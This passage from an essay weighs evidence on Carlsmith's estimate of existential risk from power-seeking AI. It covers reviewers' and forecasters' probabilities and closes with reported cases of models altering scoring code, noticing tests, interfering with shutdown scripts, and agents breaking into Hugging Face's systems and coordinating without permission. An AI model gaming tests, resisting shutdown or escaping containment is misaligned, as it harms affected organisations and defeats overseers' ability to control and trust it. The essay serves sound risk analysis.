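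One of the two top prizes went to the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. They reasoned that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. If investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term interest rates after inflation would be high, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. Rates were low, so investors apparently did not expect it. This is useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong and do not depend on Open Philanthropy. But it shows only what investors expected, and most of them may never have considered the question.

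Quintin Pope won the other top prize, $50,000 from Open Philanthropy, for criticizing the comparison with human evolution that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had used and Open Philanthropy had repeated in 2015. He argued that people pulled ahead of other animals mainly because they learn so much within a lifetime and pass it on. Since developers already train AI systems directly on that accumulated knowledge, he argued, the human case gives no reason to expect a similar sudden jump from machines.

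The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear objections, but it had less effect on who could afford to keep making them. The prize fund was about a fortieth of what the fellowships cost. An essay prize pays for a few weeks of work and a fellowship for up to five years, so a sceptic could win and then return to an unrelated job. Open Philanthropy would have had to offer critics a salary to keep them at work for as long as supporters.

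## Later tests of the argument: reviewers, forecasters and AI behaviour

Karnofsky gave no probability for a catastrophic accident in 2016. Joseph Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, supplied one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which broke the argument about accidents into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Critics could now point to the premise they doubted, which had been difficult with the looser texts of 2015 and 2016. The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but Carlsmith wrote in his post introducing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that the views were his own and not the institution's.

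### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith was worried about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

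| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Open Philanthropy's own forecasting work |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Carlsmith's analysis of a question from the 2011–12 dispute over tools and agents |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 40% | 21% | Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with additions from machine learning |
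| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Bostrom, following Omohundro |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | Bostrom, without the fast transition |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of the future's value | 95% | 5.1% | Bostrom; the definition comes from Toby Ord of FHI |

The last four premises therefore come from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but Carlsmith changed the argument. He gave less weight to a very rapid transition, to machines that improve themselves and to a single actor dominating the world. He also examined the comparison between humans and less intelligent animals, which others had mostly just repeated. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will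 decide much about how they train machines.

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Combining his lowest figures for each premise gave about 1%, and combining his highest gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new figures for the individual premises.

Multiplying many premises can also mislead. Yudkowsky calls one version of this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who is reluctant to put more than 80% on anything cannot get above about 26% for six premises together, however convincing each one is. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

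The report is also weak independent confirmation of the 2016 case. Carlsmith thanked Yudkowsky, Soares, Shulman, Christiano, Steinhardt, Dewey, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, among others, for comments, and Beckstead guided the project. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that this probably distorted his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. The report is better evidence of how well the argument holds up when written out carefully.

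### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people outside its staff to review the draft. Twelve agreed to publish their comments, and a thirteenth, an academic economist, did not. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities and invited reviewers to email or call Carlsmith while they read. The ties listed below are the closest known at or before the time of the review.

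| Reviewer | Tie to MIRI, FHI or the funder | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Head of MIRI | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had worked at AI Impacts, which MIRI hosted | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Had worked at Ought, a research group the funder supported | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Had written a philosophy paper with Soares | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | Had been an intern at FHI | 9% |
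| Christian Tarsney | Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which the funder supported | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | None known | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | Unknown | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Had written a paper for the Global Priorities Institute | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher at FHI | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Unknown | Under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Global Priorities Institute | 0.00002% |

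The five highest estimates all come from people with a tie, but nine of the twelve have one, so this would happen about 16% of the time even if ties made no difference. The lowest estimate comes from someone at an institute the funder supported, and the FHI researcher's is close to the bottom. The top two come from people linked to MIRI. Closeness to MIRI does seem to go with higher estimates, but two or three people are too few to establish that, and the cause could run the other way, since someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to work there. Open Philanthropy also chose whom to ask, so the median of about 3% is weak evidence of what philosophers or computer scientists think in general.

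Carlsmith's figures may have influenced the reviewers too. Nine of their answers to individual premises match his exactly, including three of Aschenbrenner's six. Some of these matches are coincidence, because people prefer round numbers. Rohin Shah, who had studied at Russell's centre, avoided this problem by choosing his own numbers before he looked at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, according to his Alignment Newsletter. He had commented on an earlier stage of the project, so his agreement is not entirely independent either.

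Among the reviewers, Aschenbrenner thought that other advanced AI systems, and the people using them, would probably keep a misbehaving system in check. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such a system without first learning a good deal about how to give it goals, so the alignment problem would shrink as the technology advanced. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would simply hand power over. *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares, 2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies, argues that the risk is higher because survival requires many things to go right, so the long chain of premises belongs in the argument for safety. The way the argument is structured can change the estimate considerably. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

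These people had read the same report and found different faults in it, which suggests that most of them were thinking for themselves.

### From having a goal to seeking power

Much of the dispute concerns Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's version is that people should by default expect an advanced system to seek power in ways its designers did not intend if it plans strategically towards a flawed goal.

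Carlsmith's example of a flaw without power-seeking is a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms it supplies only A. This harms the people of B but doesn't threaten anyone's future. The system would become dangerous in Carlsmith's sense if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped engineers from switching it off. He thought sufficiently capable planners would tend to do such things because power helps with almost any goal. As a simple illustration, he cited an OpenAI experiment that trained teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The players got no reward for handling the blocks and ramps around them, but both teams learned to take control of these objects because it helped them win.

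Thorstad had asked in his review for a more positive argument. In 2023 he separated two claims that he thought Carlsmith had treated as one. The first is that an agent would be better able to reach its goals if it had more power, which is nearly trivial and as true of toddlers and toads as of machines. The second is that the agent will try to take power from humanity. This does not follow from the first, because it also depends on what the agent would have to sacrifice and how likely it is to succeed.

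Suppose a system expects 10 units of whatever it values if it works as instructed, 100 if it takes over, and nothing if it tries and fails. Power would be useful to it whatever its chance of success, but trying to take over is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. With a 2% chance, an attempt would yield 2 units on average, so the system would do better to keep working as instructed.

Carlsmith had partly anticipated this. He noted that most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and the odds are poor, but most would cross the road to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people seem modest because power is hard for them to get, and a far more capable system might get it easily. Thorstad and Carlsmith therefore agree that the decision to seek power depends on the effort and the odds, but they disagree about the odds future systems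 will face. Showing that power is useful does not settle that disagreement. Carlsmith later conceded that his discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad then examined mathematical results that seem to support the claim and set out five problems with them. One of his two main examples was a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argued that none of the leading defences establishes the claim in the strong form that the case for catastrophe depends on.

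Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is so low mostly because he puts the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1% and of disempowerment at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been about 0.7%. An argument that a claim lacks support is a reason to be unsure of the claim, not to consider it almost certainly false. To justify 0.1% for alignment difficulty, he needed positive reasons to expect alignment to be easy.

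Garfinkel came closer to giving such a reason. He put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 15% and thought it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that do not seek power. He also doubted the comparison with human evolution and was wary of how much the report relied on the notion of a system's "objectives". In one example, he suggested that people rarely consider plans that involve killing someone, perhaps because their upbringing has trained them not to, and that training might do the same for machines.

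Carlsmith replied that murder hardly ever serves people's aims, partly because they care about not committing it, so they lose little by ignoring it. He expected people to think of it more often in violent and lawless places where it does serve their aims. He thought it would be "a delicate dance" for a system to understand how power would help it, pursue a flawed goal, and still consistently skip over every plan involving power. But he agreed that developers would train hard against any power-seeking they could see, and he gave a 60% probability that alignment would not be much harder. Garfinkel gave 85%.

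### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events, mostly over months or a few years. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, arranged for the company Good Judgment to have a group of them review Carlsmith's premises. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the cost. The 21 forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team with others who joined, and revised their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

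| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith that people will build such systems and have trouble controlling their goals, but far less convinced that this trouble would grow into an unstoppable disaster. They found the claim that good goals are hard to specify, which Karnofsky had inherited from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, more convincing than the claim that bad goals would lead to the end of human control.

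Some of the superforecasters' figures are odd. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for an overall answer, although medians need not multiply to the overall figure. They also gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's dangerous systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. The definitions differ, though perhaps not enough to explain the gap. Carlsmith thought the final premise was mostly a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their medians would have been 0.5%.

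Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far a record on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2070, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. But he recognised that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they did not give them. Open Philanthropy's staff had missed this point in 2015 when they treated both possible readings of the open letter as reasons for concern.

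The Forecasting Research Institute had found the same divide a year earlier. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a catastrophe from AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. One participant later objected that his group had hardly argued, so its lack of agreement does not show that the arguments fail to persuade people who study them.

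### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute then tried again with more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, made forecasts and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

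| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and Karnofsky and Beckstead commented on the report. The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so the starting figures don't show how common either view is. The lack of movement in the estimates is more informative. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Even the shift among the concerned was partly due to outside events, as half of the six who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

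Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. They measured how informative each question was and gave an example of roughly the size they found for many participants. In it, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to only 3.4%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.4%. One of the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two sides.

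The two groups agreed on more than a reader would expect from the headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a severe outcome within the next thousand years. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics expected the change to be slow. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

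One crux, whether a side's own peers changed their minds, affects how much weight agreement deserves. Each side would learn a good deal from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising news. Relying on peers in this way is sensible for an individual, but if everyone in a group does it, the group may be slow to notice that the evidence has changed.

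### Systems that cheat on their tests

The sceptics in that study gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations would move them more. Researchers had published simple demonstrations for years, and since late 2024 they have published more worrying ones from leading models. In its 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy noted Karnofsky's view that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the time. His account of how they might arise was therefore a forecast of what more capable systems would do.

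Part of that forecast was that a learning system might collect its reward without doing the job, as in his example of the tampered sensor. In 2025 METR reported that some recent models, when asked to write fast or correct programs, had altered the scoring code. OpenAI found similar cheating in its own models during training and could often see it in the models' written reasoning. Anthropic described models that wrote programs to pass particular tests without solving the underlying problem.

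METR, OpenAI and Anthropic all have links to Open Philanthropy. METR takes donations and began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and Open Philanthropy supported. OpenAI received the $30 million grant. Anthropic employs Karnofsky, and Moskovitz was an early investor. But companies gain nothing by advertising that their products cheat, and Google DeepMind, which pays for its own research, had published a collection of such cases in 2020, though the collection's lead author, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The ties matter less for this evidence than for opinions, because a programmer who has never heard of MIRI can read the altered code.

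Karnofsky had also warned that bad behaviour might emerge only in complicated real situations. Researchers have since found that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a different reason to distrust tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had already listed this awareness as a separate precondition when it reworked Carlsmith's premises. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that Open Philanthropy helped to start, reported that some models often remarked that they were being tested. Anthropic found the same that autumn when it tested one of its models with Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute is publicly funded, though one of its leaders, Jade Leung, had earlier worked at FHI's centre for AI governance.

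A model that recognises a test may behave just as well in real use, but if its behaviour depends on recognising the test, the results are harder to trust. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of cases, a fifth of the real rate.

The resistance to being switched off in Karnofsky's example has less support. In 2025 Palisade Research, which has received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script so that they could finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, traced the behaviour mainly to unclear instructions and found that the model complied when they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority. Their result is evidence against interpreting the behaviour as a drive for survival,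 and it came from a laboratory that does not depend on the funder.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source, so the evidence that the break-in happened does not depend on the AI safety field. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published accounts in August. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Redwood. METR reported that many supposedly separate agents had exchanged messages without permission and joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

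The forms of unintended power-seeking that Carlsmith lists as possible include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The agents did all of these, apparently to get a better score, and this is the closest public case to what Bostrom and Karnofsky described. It also bears on Thorstad's objection, because access would have been useful to the agents and they actually took it. He might reply that the evaluation had assigned them to hack, so their behaviour could have come from a poor grasp of where the exercise ended, without any general tendency to seek power.

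The motive is also a matter of interpretation, and the groups that interpreted it are close to the funder's network. The British institute provides a partial check because it had its own access and its own reasons to look. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release OpenAI model, with some safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its assigned task in some runs of a simulated exercise. However, this was a simulation and involved a different model.

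### How far the behaviour reaches

| Step in the 2016 argument about accidents | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A system may satisfy its formal goal in a way its designers did not intend | Strong, from several laboratories |
| Testing may fail to reveal bad behaviour | Moderate; models notice some tests, but how often this changes their behaviour is uncertain |
| A system may take resources or access to serve its goal | Some, including the July 2026 break-in |
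| A system may protect itself from correction | Weak, and mostly from staged experiments |
| The harm may become global and permanent | None |

People who expected AI to remain manageable could also expect it to cheat sometimes, so the cheating is only weak evidence for Carlsmith's catastrophe. For example, if cheating of this kind was 95% likely if the catastrophe is coming and 70% likely if it is not, someone who started at his 5% should move to about 6.7%. The same observations are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that ordinary training leaves a gap between the goal people intend and the one a system pursues, because that claim would have been in doubt if the cheating had never appeared.

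The damage so far is also far below Carlsmith's threshold for a high-impact failure, $1 trillion, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller accidents to come before any large one and put a 35% chance on the large one never happening, partly because people would learn from the smaller ones. OpenAI moved to contain its agents within days of tracing the attack to them, which is consistent with the superforecasters' low figure for disempowerment. But those agents were not far more capable than their makers, as the systems in Carlsmith's fifth premise might be.
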